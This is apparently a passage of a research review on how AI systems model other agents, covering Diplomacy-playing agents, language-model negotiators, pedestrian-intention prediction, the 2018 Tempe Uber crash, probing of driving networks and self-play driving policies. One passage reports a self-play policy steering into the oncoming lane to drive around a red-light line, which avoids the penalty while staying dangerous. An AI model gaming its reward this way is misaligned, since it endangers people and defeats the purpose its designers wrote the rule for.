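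Richelieu played only against other programs, including Cicero. In games with messages, where one program played three countries and the other played four, Richelieu won slightly more often than Cicero (about 6.8 per cent of the time per country, compared with 6.1). Guan and colleagues also tested parts of the system by adding them one at a time. Instructions to model the other players raised the win rate only from 0.4 to 0.7 per cent, and intermediate goals then raised it to 3.3 per cent. The order may matter, since the planning component uses the information about other players.

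The researchers report that Richelieu identified relationships correctly about 86 per cent of the time and other players' intentions about 75 per cent of the time. Every player in this test was a version of Richelieu, because the researchers could not otherwise check its guesses against what the other players had recorded. They also do not report how accurate random guessing would be. The figures show that the agent can often predict players that reason as it does, but this may not carry over to people.

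Other agents have needed less specialised training than Cicero. *DipLLM* (2025) reports that a language model fine-tuned on Diplomacy data beat Cicero in the version without messages, using 1.5 per cent as much data as Cicero did. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, showed that off-the-shelf language models can play the full game, including messages, without fine-tuning. Larger models did best. Both projects compared programs with one another, so neither shows how well such agents negotiate with people.

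Cicero's engineers trained networks specifically to predict Diplomacy players. An off-the-shelf language model has learned from human writing how people bargain, make promises and apologise, without being trained to model Diplomacy players in particular. Richelieu combines the two approaches, because its engineers wrote prompts that make the model apply this general knowledge to each opponent.

### Negotiating without a model of the speaker

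Replacing human language with a fixed protocol can reduce the need for a model of the speaker. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, built Diplomacy agents that agree on joint plans through binding contracts. An agent doesn't have to judge whether its partner will keep a binding contract, but it still has to find terms the partner will accept. Even these agents began with networks that imitated human moves.

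Ordinary promises in Diplomacy are not binding, so a message is useful to an agent mainly as evidence of what the sender will do. To use messages well, the agent therefore needs at least some way to predict the sender's behaviour. It could ignore messages instead, but in Meta's tests a version of Cicero that neither sent nor read them scored 10.5 per cent against six full versions, below the even share of 14.3 per cent.

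This prediction can be shallow. Cicero negotiated with people well enough to succeed in the league, although it represented their aims mainly as likely moves on the current turn. Newer language models also seem to follow what a partner says better than what the partner wants. *Mind or Message?* (2026) examined 160 negotiations between language-model agents whose true preferences the researchers knew. The agents almost always reached agreement, but they lost 20.5 per cent of the value they could have shared. In 76.6 per cent of deals, they missed an issue on which both sides wanted the same thing.

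The researchers then changed one detail of the negotiations at a time and asked the agents about their partners again. An agent's estimate of its partner's preferences shifted when only the agent's own stake had changed. The agents were also better at predicting what their partners would say they believed than at working out the facts those beliefs were about.

A better model of the partner seems to improve negotiation. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) first trained a small language model with rewards for favourable agreements, which teaches it about the other side only indirectly. The researchers also trained it explicitly in skills such as predicting how the other side would respond to a planned move. Both its predictions and its negotiation results improved.

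## What driving networks know about the drivers and pedestrians around them

A self-driving system can't negotiate with most of the people around it, so it has to predict what they will do mainly from how they move. Engineers usually design a component to make these predictions, but some driving networks have none and learn only to drive. Researchers who examined the internal workings of two such networks found only weak information about where other vehicles would go, and before collisions it became clearer only in about the last second.

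### Forecasting modules

In a conventional self-driving system, perception software detects objects and sorts them into categories such as car, cyclist and pedestrian. A forecasting module then predicts where each of them will go, and a planner chooses a path that avoids them. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (Camara, Bellotto and colleagues, 2020) surveyed ways to model pedestrians. The simplest models assume that people walk in smooth curves towards a known goal. Others infer the destination, and the most elaborate use game theory to represent how a pedestrian and a car respond to each other. The survey concluded that models of walking were good but that psychological and social modelling was still an open research question.

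Forecasters learn from recordings. In the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of traffic scenes from the self-driving company Waymo, a forecaster typically receives about one second of movement and predicts the next eight. A car at a junction might turn or go straight on, so the forecaster outputs several candidate paths, often six. One common score measures the error of the best candidate:

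minADE = minₖ (1/T) Σₜ ‖ŷₖ(t) − y(t)‖

Here y(t) is the road user's actual position at time t, ŷₖ(t) is the position on candidate path k, and T is the number of time steps. The other five candidates can be badly wrong without affecting this score. Benchmarks therefore also use ranking scores, which are higher when the forecaster gives the most confidence to the right path. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) describes a forecaster that scores 0.449 and 0.445 out of a perfect 1 on Waymo's two ranking measures. Combining forecasts from several copies raises the scores to 0.474 and 0.467.

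### Does this pedestrian want to cross?

Some designed models also estimate what a pedestrian intends. Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) built a dataset for this, *PIE*, from more than six hours of driving in downtown Toronto. They define intention as a state of mind that nobody can observe directly. Interviewing people on the street was impractical, so they showed short clips of 1,842 pedestrians to other people and asked, "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" Five people in a laboratory rated every clip on a five-point scale, and online workers added ten more ratings per clip. The label was the average rating, rounded to yes or no.

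The raters agreed closely, but their labels show what observers thought a pedestrian wanted, which may be wrong. According to these labels, 898 people wanted to cross but did not, 512 wanted to and did, and 430 did not want to. Intention and action therefore differed in about half of the cases, so a model that accurately predicted one would predict the other poorly.

A network learns to reproduce the labels from images cropped around the pedestrian and the pedestrian's position in each frame. Yao, Atkins and colleagues (2021), in *Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction*, used the standard penalty for yes-or-no questions:

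penalty = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 if the label is yes and 0 if it is no, and p is the network's estimated probability of yes. When the label is yes, the penalty is 0.11 for an estimate of 0.9 and 2.30 for an estimate of 0.1. Yao and colleagues added similar penalties for errors about what the person was doing at that moment, such as waiting or walking towards the crossing point, and about what the person would do next. They reasoned that intentions produce actions, so future actions are evidence of a present intention.

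Rasouli and colleagues' network matched the intention labels 79 per cent of the time. But about 77 per cent of all pedestrians in the dataset are labelled "yes", so always guessing yes would have done almost as well, unless the test portion had a different mix.

Newer networks usually predict whether a pedestrian goes on to cross, which can be verified. *TrajFusionNet+* (2026) uses a set-up in which the network receives 0.53 seconds of video and predicts whether the pedestrian will cross one to two seconds later. The predictor in *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026) is 92 per cent accurate on PIE. When it predicted a crossing, it was right 84 per cent of the time (its precision), and it found 81 per cent of the actual crossings (its recall). These figures imply that only about a quarter of the test cases were crossings, so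 always predicting "no" would have been right about three-quarters of the time.

People also get some of these predictions wrong. In *NightSteps* (2026), participants who said they held a driving licence watched night-time footage from six cities and correctly predicted 88 per cent of 115 potential crossings. The videos differ from those in PIE, so the two results do not show whether software or people are better.

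A car's own movements also affect what pedestrians do. Amann, Probst and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model*, built this effect into a planner at Honda's European research institute. Their model uses the time gap τ, which is the car's distance from the pedestrian divided by its speed, and the rate τ̇ at which that gap changes. The probability that the pedestrian decides to cross at a given moment is

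α = βΨ(τ̇) + (1 − β)Φ(τ)

where Φ(τ) = 1/(1 + exp(−1.2(τ − 5))), Ψ(τ̇) = 1/(1 + exp(−1.7(τ̇ − 0.5))), and β sets the relative weight of the two.

Suppose a car is 30 metres away and travelling at 10 metres per second. The time gap is three seconds, and Φ is 8 per cent. If the car keeps its speed, Ψ is 7 per cent. If it brakes just hard enough to stop at the pedestrian, Ψ is 15 per cent, and if it brakes three times as hard, Ψ is 50 per cent. The planner can therefore brake early and firmly to persuade someone that it is safe to cross. Like Cicero's message filter, it chooses an action partly for its predicted effect on a person, although here the aim is to cooperate. Amann and colleagues tested the planner only in simulation.

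### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk at that point. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's software had predicted about her.

The software gave objects likely goals based on their categories, then combined each goal with the object's earlier positions to predict a path. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane was normally expected to continue along it. The software gave pedestrians away from a crosswalk no explicit goal and treated unknown objects as stationary. When an object's category changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions. The table shows the result.

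| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
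| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, because false alarms could cause dangerous manoeuvres. After that delay, the maximum braking that Uber allowed could not prevent a collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The human operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been streaming a television show and looked up about a second before impact.

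The NTSB wrote that the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software might still have predicted a crossing from Herzberg's speed and direction if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian. Instead, it kept changing her category and discarding her earlier positions each time, although a straight line through them would have pointed towards the car's lane. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its category changes. Fortune (2019) reported that, according to Uber, the revised version would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

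A much simpler system might also have saved Herzberg. Volvo, which made the car, had fitted automatic emergency braking, but it was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. It had to detect that a pedestrian was on a collision path, but not estimate what she wanted. The crash therefore does little to show that safe driving requires a detailed model of people's intentions, though it is good evidence that a deliberately designed model can be dangerous if it is bad.

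### What a network learns when it is trained only to drive

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for implicit predictions in driving networks trained on Waymo's scenes. One network learned to reproduce the recorded driver's next action from up to 80,000 scenes (behavioural cloning). Another learned by practising in simulation with copies of itself, using up to 10,000 scenes (reinforcement learning).

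The cloned network is designed to model the driver it imitates, but it isn't trained to predict the other drivers, so anything it encodes about them is implicit. Anything the reinforcement-learning policy encodes about other drivers is also implicit, although it may learn how its copies drive instead of how people do.

The third network, SMART, learned to forecast the paths of several vehicles at once. Because it was designed to predict other vehicles, it serves mainly as a comparison.

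The researchers divided the area around each network's car into an 8 by 8 grid, with cells 12.5 metres wide. They trained linear probes on the network's activations to predict which cell another vehicle would occupy one, two, three or four seconds later, and trained other probes on the raw input for comparison. They scored the probes by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over the 64 cells so that rare positions counted as much as common ones. Random guessing would score at most about 2 per cent.

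The table shows how many percentage points the probes gained from reading a network's activations instead of its raw input.

| Training scenes | Cloning, 1 second ahead | Cloning, 4 seconds ahead | Reinforcement learning, 1 second ahead | Reinforcement learning, 4 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 5.6 | −0.8 |
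| 80,000 | 6.1 | 1.6 | – | – |

Both networks therefore made other vehicles' positions one second ahead easier to read than they were in the input. For the cloned network, however, the probes' total score stayed below 10 per cent, compared with more than 50 per cent for probes of its own car's future position. The cloned network's later layers held slightly less information about other vehicles than its earlier ones, perhaps because they were closer to the choice of an action.

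The cloned network's probe scores and driving improved with more data up to about 10,000 scenes, then roughly levelled off. The information it gained was mostly about easy cases. At 80,000 scenes, the gain in accuracy one second ahead was 11.5 points for vehicles going straight and 8.3 points for turning ones. With more data, the gain also became more concentrated on vehicles that would be close to the network's car a second later. Among nearby vehicles, though, the activations did not clearly hold more information about those approaching than about those moving away.

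The reinforcement-learning results are harder to interpret. As the number of scenes rose from 100 to 10,000, the policy's rate of collisions with other vehicles fell from 9.1 to 2.3 per cent, and its rate of reaching its goal rose from 49 to 99 per cent. But its activations lost almost all their advantage over the raw input for predicting where others would be three and four seconds later.

Jeon and colleagues suggest that the policy increasingly prioritises the near future, partly because it receives only a single moment as input, while the cloned network receives five. A policy that can react ten times a second may not need long forecasts. The information may also still have been there in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

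### Predictions that come too late

The average score could hide good predictions of the few vehicles that matter, so Jeon and colleagues examined simulated drives that ended in a collision. They compared the probes' confidence in the correct cell shortly before the crash with their average confidence over whole drives.

The signal for the cloned network was weak and diffuse at four, three and two seconds before the collision. It became clearly concentrated around the network's own car only in the last second, which the researchers consider too late to avoid a collision effectively. The reinforcement-learning policy showed a similar pattern, but the researchers had far fewer of its collisions to examine.

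The analysis includes drives that ended in a crash but not near misses, so it doesn't show how these networks handle danger in general. The signal may arrive earlier when the network brakes or swerves in time to avoid a crash.

### Changing the predictions inside a network

To test whether the networks used these predictions, Jeon and colleagues intervened on them, as Bush and colleagues had done with the Sokoban agent. They changed an early layer's representation of where another vehicle was going, then used a second probe, on a later layer, to check whether the planned path of the network's own car had changed.

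In most scenes, the researchers changed the other vehicle's predicted path so that it got in the way of the network's own car, to see whether the car's plan would adapt. In the other scenes, they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one. The table shows how often the plan changed as intended.

| Network | Adapted to a conflict | Recovered after a correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
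| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

The cloned network changed its route in 20 of 23 cases but sped up in only 4 of the 15 cases that called for it. The other two networks sped up in about 70 per cent of such cases.

This is reasonable evidence that the information about other vehicles affects planning, but it is weaker than the Sokoban result. Bush and colleagues counted how often the agent took the new route and compared this with the effect of random directions. Jeon and colleagues measured a change in the decoded plan, which might not change how the car drives. They tried random positions in only a few examples, so the success rate for arbitrary changes is unknown. Some of these positions left the plan unchanged and others corrupted it.

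*Words in Motion* (Taş and Wagner, 2024) applied a similar method to three forecasting networks. Probes predicted a road user's speed, acceleration, direction of turn and type from the networks' activations with high accuracy. The results for speed and acceleration are unsurprising, because the networks receive both as inputs.

Taş and Wagner also steered the networks' forecasts. For speed, they collected activations for slow and fast road users, subtracted one set from the other, and extracted the main direction in which the two sets differed. Adding a multiple of this "control vector" to the activations changed the forecast while keeping the predicted movement physically feasible. They built similar vectors for acceleration, for turning left or right, and for the difference between a pedestrian and a vehicle. The internal features therefore affect the forecasts. But these networks were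 designed to predict road users, so the result shows how such a model works internally, not that one arises without being designed.

### Other cars as clues to the road

A network can also use information about other road users without treating them as people who might get in its way. Jeon and colleagues removed vehicles at random from 10,000 test scenes. When the network's car was alone, it left the road more often and made less progress towards its goal, even though driving should have been easier. The problem shrank with more training data. The researchers suspect Waymo's recordings contain too few empty roads for a network to learn to drive on them.

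Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, found something similar in forecasting models. They asked five people to watch each scene and mark every road user who could have influenced the driver of the car that recorded it. Only 13 per cent of road users were marked by at least one of the five and so counted as relevant. The researchers then deleted all the others and ran several forecasting models again to predict the recording car's path.

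Deleting irrelevant road users should not have affected the forecasts, but it raised or lowered the error in a typical scene by 7 to 23 centimetres, or 25 to 38 per cent of the forecaster's average error. The increases and decreases largely cancelled out. For one forecaster, MultiPath++, the average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, and 43 per cent of its forecasts improved. A few forecasts changed by more than a metre, and in one example the forecaster no longer predicted the right turn that the car made.

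The forecasters distinguished relevant road users from irrelevant ones to some extent. Deleting the relevant ones changed the error by 14.5 centimetres on average, compared with 5.1 centimetres for deleting an equal number of irrelevant ones.

Roelofs and colleagues offer several explanations for the sensitivity to irrelevant road users, including overfitting and a shortage of nearly empty scenes in training. They also found cases where deleting these road users made the forecast break the rules of the road map. The forecaster may have been using other cars to locate the road, even though it also had a detailed map. If so, some of its apparent attention to other drivers is really a way of locating the road. This makes it hard to infer that a network models people from the fact that it responds to them, since parked cars would also show where the road is.

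### Positions and intentions

A network could predict where someone will be without representing what they want. A cyclist's position a second from now depends mostly on their current position and speed, so simple physics could be enough to predict it. The comparison with raw input doesn't fully rule this out, because a linear probe on the raw input may be unable to do even that calculation. The probes' gains could therefore come from a network that extrapolates motion well but represents nothing about the people involved.

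Pu, Xie and Liu (2026) argue in *VLM-VPI* that current self-driving systems lack explicit reasoning about intentions. They say that both modular systems, such as Waymo's, and networks that go directly from sensor data to driving actions, such as Tesla's, treat pedestrians as patterns of movement. Earlier movement may not show that someone standing still is about to step into the road, or that someone already crossing will turn back when they notice the car.

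They propose adding language models that describe the scene and predict whether a pedestrian will yield. In 112 simulated scenarios, their system classified intentions correctly 92.3 per cent of the time, compared with 78.4 per cent for hand-written rules and 73.5 to 82.4 per cent for networks trained on pedestrians' paths. Across 200 simulated cases, it reduced dangerous conflicts from 124 to 33.

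These results suggest that information beyond movement is useful, but simulated pedestrians have only the intentions a programmer gave them. The test on real footage from PIE had only 24 scenarios, of which the system got 21 right. The claim about existing systems is less well supported than the case for the new one, because Pu and colleagues base their account of Waymo's and Tesla's software on earlier publications and did not examine the networks. A system without an explicit component for intentions can still encode something about them, just as the cloned network encodes other vehicles' positions without a component for predicting them.

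A network can also perform well without inferring intentions if it receives them as input. Jeon and colleagues list each surrounding vehicle's goal position among the inputs to their cloned and reinforcement-learning networks. A real car would have to infer where other drivers were going, so these networks had an easier task. The study's probes covered only vehicles, so they don't show what such networks encode about pedestrians.

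The PIE dataset would allow a more direct test. Some pedestrians in it stand at the kerb waiting for the car to pass so they can cross, while others are waiting for a bus or talking to someone. Researchers could train a probe to tell the two groups apart from the activations of a network that had learned only to drive. If the probe did much better than an equally capable classifier given only the pedestrians' positions and speeds, the network would be encoding more than motion. An intervention could then test whether the car slows down more for someone the network represents as wanting to cross.

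## Driving policies trained without human driving data

In 2025, researchers at Apple trained a driving policy entirely in simulation, without recordings of human drivers, and it beat the best earlier systems on three standard benchmarks. Policies like this are relevant to Kumar and Garrabrant's conjecture that training in a generated world makes human models less likely. They also show how well a system can drive without human examples, although this depends on who the other drivers are and how much knowledge of human roads the designers built in.

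### One network, many kinds of driver

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator called Gigaflow and the driving policy trained in it. Gigaflow runs 38,400 worlds at once. In each world, it places up to 150 road users at random on one of eight road maps, which it stretches, skews and mirrors for variety, and gives each road user a destination. In less than ten days of training on one machine with eight graphics processors, the simulated road users covered 1.6 billion kilometres, equivalent to about 9,500 years of driving.

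A single network controls all of these road users, from large vehicles to some as small as a pedestrian. It receives the size of the vehicle it is steering and a set of weights that determine that vehicle's reward. The weights differ from one road user to the next. For example, a collision at a speed of v metres per second costs

penalty = α + 0.1v

where the simulator draws α at random between 0 and 3. Reaching a waypoint earns 1 point. At 10 metres per second, a collision therefore costs a driver with α = 0 only one point, as much as a single waypoint earns, but it costs a driver with α = 3 four points. Other weights set the cost of running a red light, braking hard or driving against the traffic. Some drivers therefore become cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive on the wrong side of the road. The simulator also makes up to 5 per cent of drivers occasionally blind to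 other vehicles, and makes up to 10 per cent brake sharply at random moments.

During training, the network receives the position, direction, speed and size of up to 20 nearby road users, but not their destinations or reward weights. It also has no memory, so it can't estimate how reckless a driver is by watching them over time, the way the Overcooked agents estimated their partners' speed. It has to choose actions that work reasonably well whichever kind of driver is nearby.

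The policy can still react to what another car is doing. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues scripted a nearby car to either keep a constant speed or do something unexpected, and left everything else the same. The policy changed lanes to avoid a car that cut in, and overtook one that stopped in the road. A second network, which estimates future reward, gave low values to positions just in front of a moving car. Those low values require some forecast of where the car will be, but its speed and direction are enough to make one.

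Some skills took a long time to appear. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. Early in training, the cars left their lanes and crashed. They merged reliably only after about 90 million kilometres of driving.

### Three benchmarks with software traffic

The researchers tested the same policy on all three benchmarks without further training. CARLA uses hand-designed situations on routes of one to three kilometres, while nuPlan and Waymax use short scenes from recordings of real traffic. The scores below are out of 100.

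| Benchmark | Gigaflow policy | Best earlier system | What controlled the other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (average of three sets of routes) | 94.7 | 88.3 | Hand-written rules |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 | A car-following formula, along the centre of the lane |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 | A car-following formula, along a recorded driver's path |

The researchers devised the Waymax score themselves, but their policy also did better on the underlying figures. It collided in 0.43 per cent of scenes, compared with 4.59 per cent for a network trained by behavioural cloning.

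The paper's summary describes the recorded scenes as tests "amidst human drivers", which is misleading. As Cusumano-Towner and colleagues explain later in the paper, software controlled the other vehicles. In nuPlan and Waymax, these vehicles begin where real ones were, but the Intelligent Driver Model then sets their speed:

acceleration = a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v the vehicle's speed, v₀ its driver's desired speed, s the distance to whatever is ahead, and s\* a safe distance. A vehicle at half its desired speed, with twice the safe distance ahead, accelerates at 1 − 1/16 − 1/4, or 69 per cent of the maximum. If the gap shrinks to the safe distance, the acceleration becomes −1/16 of the maximum, so the vehicle brakes gently. The formula describes how drivers follow one another, but not how they negotiate a junction or decide to let someone in.

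The comparison with earlier systems is still fair, because they faced the same kind of traffic. But it shows only that the policy drives well among simple, fairly predictable vehicles. The benchmarks also contain some real human movement, since pedestrians in nuPlan repeat their recorded movements, but they don't react to the car. Of the policy's 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes, four happened because a pedestrian walked into the car while it was stationary or swerving away.

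Another widely quoted result is that the policy averaged 3 million kilometres between incidents, while American drivers have a police-reported crash about every 829,000 kilometres. These figures are not comparable because every other driver in that test was a copy of the same policy, with its weights set for cautious driving.

The researchers also measured how closely the policy resembles human drivers, using a test in which it controls the vehicles in a recorded scene. The score is higher when the recorded behaviour would have been likely under the policy. The policy scored 0.62, compared with 0.50 for vehicles that never move, 0.66 for the best imitation system and 0.72 for the recorded drivers. It avoided collisions well, but its speed was much less human-like. It scored 0.26 for speed, while the five imitation systems that beat it overall scored 0.43 to 0.48.

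### What the designers supplied

Gigaflow's training used no record of human drivers' actions, but it included plenty of information about human roads. The maps have lanes, junctions and traffic lights, and the network receives the direction of each lane and the distance to its destination along the road. Besides reaching the destination and avoiding collisions, the reward's nine main terms cover staying on the road, keeping to the centre of a lane, facing the right way, stopping at red lights and avoiding uncomfortable acceleration. The researchers also added the random faults to imitate human drivers who are inattentive or stop without warning.

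Gigaflow's map marks the direction of each lane and its reward usually favours following it, so the policy did not have to learn which side of the road people use. nuPlan's recordings include places where traffic keeps left, and a policy that follows the marked direction can drive there without any information about the local people.

The designers knew which behaviour human traffic requires and wrote it into these rewards and maps as rules, so the policy has less to learn from people. But the rewards and maps are not a model of people, because they don't let the policy predict what a particular driver will do.

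### Who gives way in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) of the University of Tartu in Estonia studied what happens when designers leave out a rule. They adapted Gigaflow's approach to a detailed map of their city, where they hope to use the policy on real roads. They penalised running red lights but did not reward giving way at side roads. A car has to stop at a give-way line only if someone is coming, so penalising every crossing would be wrong, and they have not found a general way to calculate whether a car has given way.

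Researchers built 63 scenarios in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if both kept their speed. The same policy drove both cars, and they never collided. People follow the rule that the car on the side road gives way, but here it did so in only 41 per cent of the scenarios, and the car on the main road gave way in the rest. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the network, the outcome changed in just one scenario.

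The two cars therefore coordinated perfectly without using the road marking that people rely on to decide who goes first. As with taking Munich in Diplomacy, their arrangement worked among copies of the same policy but differed from the human one. A person on the main road would normally keep going. Because the test used only copies, it doesn't show whether the policy would stop in time for such a driver.

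The policy's behaviour towards pedestrians was also inconsistent. When a pedestrian stood waiting at a crosswalk, the car stopped in 39 per cent of 64 scenarios. When the pedestrian was already crossing, the car yielded in 85 per cent, by passing behind them (71 per cent) or stopping (14 per cent), and drove across in front of them in the other 15 per cent. In training, the policy had a reason to avoid hitting pedestrians. But they followed fixed paths, so stopping for one never caused that person to cross, and the policy could not learn that waiting helps pedestrians.

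Other failures came from relying on other cars to cooperate. During training, every other moving car was a copy of the policy and could help avoid a crash. In CARLA, the policy sometimes tried to pass a vehicle while another was coming towards it. Both cars braked in time, but then neither moved out of the way. Of the policy's 15 collisions with vehicles, two happened because it did not give way at a four-way stop, and three happened while it was passing in the oncoming lane.

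The training records support this explanation. Each simulated driver had a random weight between 0 and 1 for avoiding collisions. About 19 per cent of randomly chosen pairs would include a driver with a weight below 0.1, but such drivers were involved in 49 per cent of collisions. The other driver's weight made little difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that avoiding a collision takes cooperation, so a careful driver can't always prevent one alone.

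Written rules can also fail in ways that understanding their purpose would prevent. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction. In about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers examined in CARLA, the policy moved into the oncoming lane and drove around the line, which avoided the penalty but was still dangerous.

The Tartu policies were much weaker than Gigaflow's, which limits what their failures show about self-play in general. Their networks were about a tenth of the size, and the better-studied of the two scored between 17 and 29 on the three CARLA route sets, compared with 92 to 99 for Gigaflow. Gigaflow's policy also committed very few red-light or stop-sign violations there, even though its red-light penalty seems to have been similar. More training might therefore fix the collisions and deadlocks. It is less likely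 to correct the priority rule at side roads, because self-play does not reward copies of a policy for switching to the human rule if they already avoid each other reliably.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

Designers can use a small amount of human data to supply driving conventions instead of writing more rules. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues gave their policies 1 point for reaching a destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and no other rewards. They warn that a policy trained on these rewards alone may learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

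As with Diplodocus in Diplomacy, training penalised the policy for departing from an anchor policy, here a behavioural clone of 30 minutes of recorded driving (200 drives of nine seconds each). The clone completed only 37 per cent of test scenes without colliding or leaving the road, while the policy anchored to it completed 97 per cent. The anchored policy trained through self-play for the equivalent of about 63 years, so it had far more opportunity than the clone to learn from mistakes.

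In the main test, the policy controlled one car in 10,000 new scenes while other road users repeated their recorded movements. A collision counted as the policy's fault if the other road user was in front and the policy's car was moving towards them. SMART, the comparison system, learned to imitate recorded traffic. The table shows the percentage of scenes with each outcome.

| Policy | Human driving data | At-fault collision | Any collision | Left the road | Reached destination with no collision and without leaving the road |
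|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 96.7 |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 94.1 |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 96.8 |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 97.3 |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 97.6 |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5 | 17.9 | 16.8 | 37.9 |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 65.4 |

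Adding thirty minutes of human driving data cut the policy's at-fault collisions by two-thirds, to less than half the rate of an imitation system trained on about 2,500 times as much driving. The remaining at-fault collisions were also milder, with the share that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour falling from 23.3 to 2.0 per cent. But with the human data the policy left the road more often, so its overall success rate was almost the same as without it.

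The advantage over imitation also depends on the scenes. In the 200 scenes where the recorded paths crossed most often, the policy with 30 minutes of data had an at-fault collision rate of 2.6 per cent, about the same as SMART's 2.7 per cent with 52 days of data. Self-play without an anchor had a higher rate, 4.9 per cent.

It is less clear what the policy learned from the human data. The biggest change was in its pace. The policy finished a drive in 3.8 seconds on average without an anchor and 6.4 seconds with one. Its average distance from the human driver's position fell from 13.3 to 5.6 metres along the direction of travel, but only from 2.4 to 1.3 metres sideways. Reinforcement learning usually gives more weight to early rewards than late ones, which encourages a policy to rush. The anchor may have helped mainly by slowing the policy down. If so, a suitable speed penalty might bring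 some of the same benefit without human data. In the researchers' videos, however, the anchored policy also kept larger gaps, cut in less and gave way at junctions.

The test favours policies that keep to human timing, whether or not they could handle a live driver who hesitates or insists on going first. The other people in the test are recorded, so they can't react to the policy. They were responding to the person who originally drove the car it now controls. If the policy reaches a junction two seconds earlier than that person did, the others behave as though the car were still further back.

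The researchers also trained policies in recorded traffic rather than with copies of the policy. These policies had at-fault collision rates of 0.2 to 0.3 per cent in the recorded traffic, lower than any policy in the table, but 0.8 to 1.2 per cent among copies of themselves. A low rate in recorded traffic may therefore partly reflect practice with people who never respond to what the policy does.

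Even the policies without an anchor used some information from human driving. Their starting positions and destinations came from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, so they practised on trips that people had made. The variety of scenes mattered a great deal. A policy trained with 30 minutes of data for the anchor but only ten scenes for self-play had an at-fault collision rate of 14 per cent.

### Other ways to use human recordings

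*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) anchored self-play to a much larger model of human traffic, trained on Waymo's recordings. At each step, this model calculates how likely a human driver is to take each action. The policy receives extra reward for likely actions and a penalty for straying from the model's probabilities. On a later version of the realism test used for Gigaflow, the anchored policy scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for self-play without an anchor and 0.766 for the large model. The anchor raised the score by more for pedestrians and cyclists, whose behaviour is less regular, from 0.648 to 0.729.

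The quality of the human model made little difference. Chang and colleagues also tried a small model that scored 0.636 on its own, and the policy anchored to it still reached 0.732. Together with the result from the weak 30-minute clone, this suggests that a rough model of human driving is enough to steer self-play towards human habits, and that the policy learns most of its skill through practice.

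The realism score is an imperfect measure of whether a policy suits people. In one scene, the recorded driver turned into a car park while the policy drove straight. The policy lost points even though it stayed on the road and did nothing wrong. When faulty sensor data show a recorded car leaving the road, a policy scores higher if it does the same.

Researchers at the carmaker Xiaomi argue that learning from human examples can limit a driving policy. *DriveZero* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes DriveRL, a policy that began as a random network and learned by reinforcement learning, without imitating anyone. On the nuPlan scenes used for Gigaflow, DriveRL scored 94.3 and Gigaflow scored 93.8. When the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, DriveRL scored 95.2, while replaying the original human driver's path scored 93.5. Human drivers do not try to maximise this score, so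 the result does not show that DriveRL drives better than they do.

DriveRL was trained on human data, though not on human demonstrations. Its training scenes and destinations came from 922,703 recorded scenes, and in half of the training the other road users followed their recorded paths. Any regularities in those paths could help the policy earn reward, so it could have learned an implicit model of how people move, although the researchers did not test for one.

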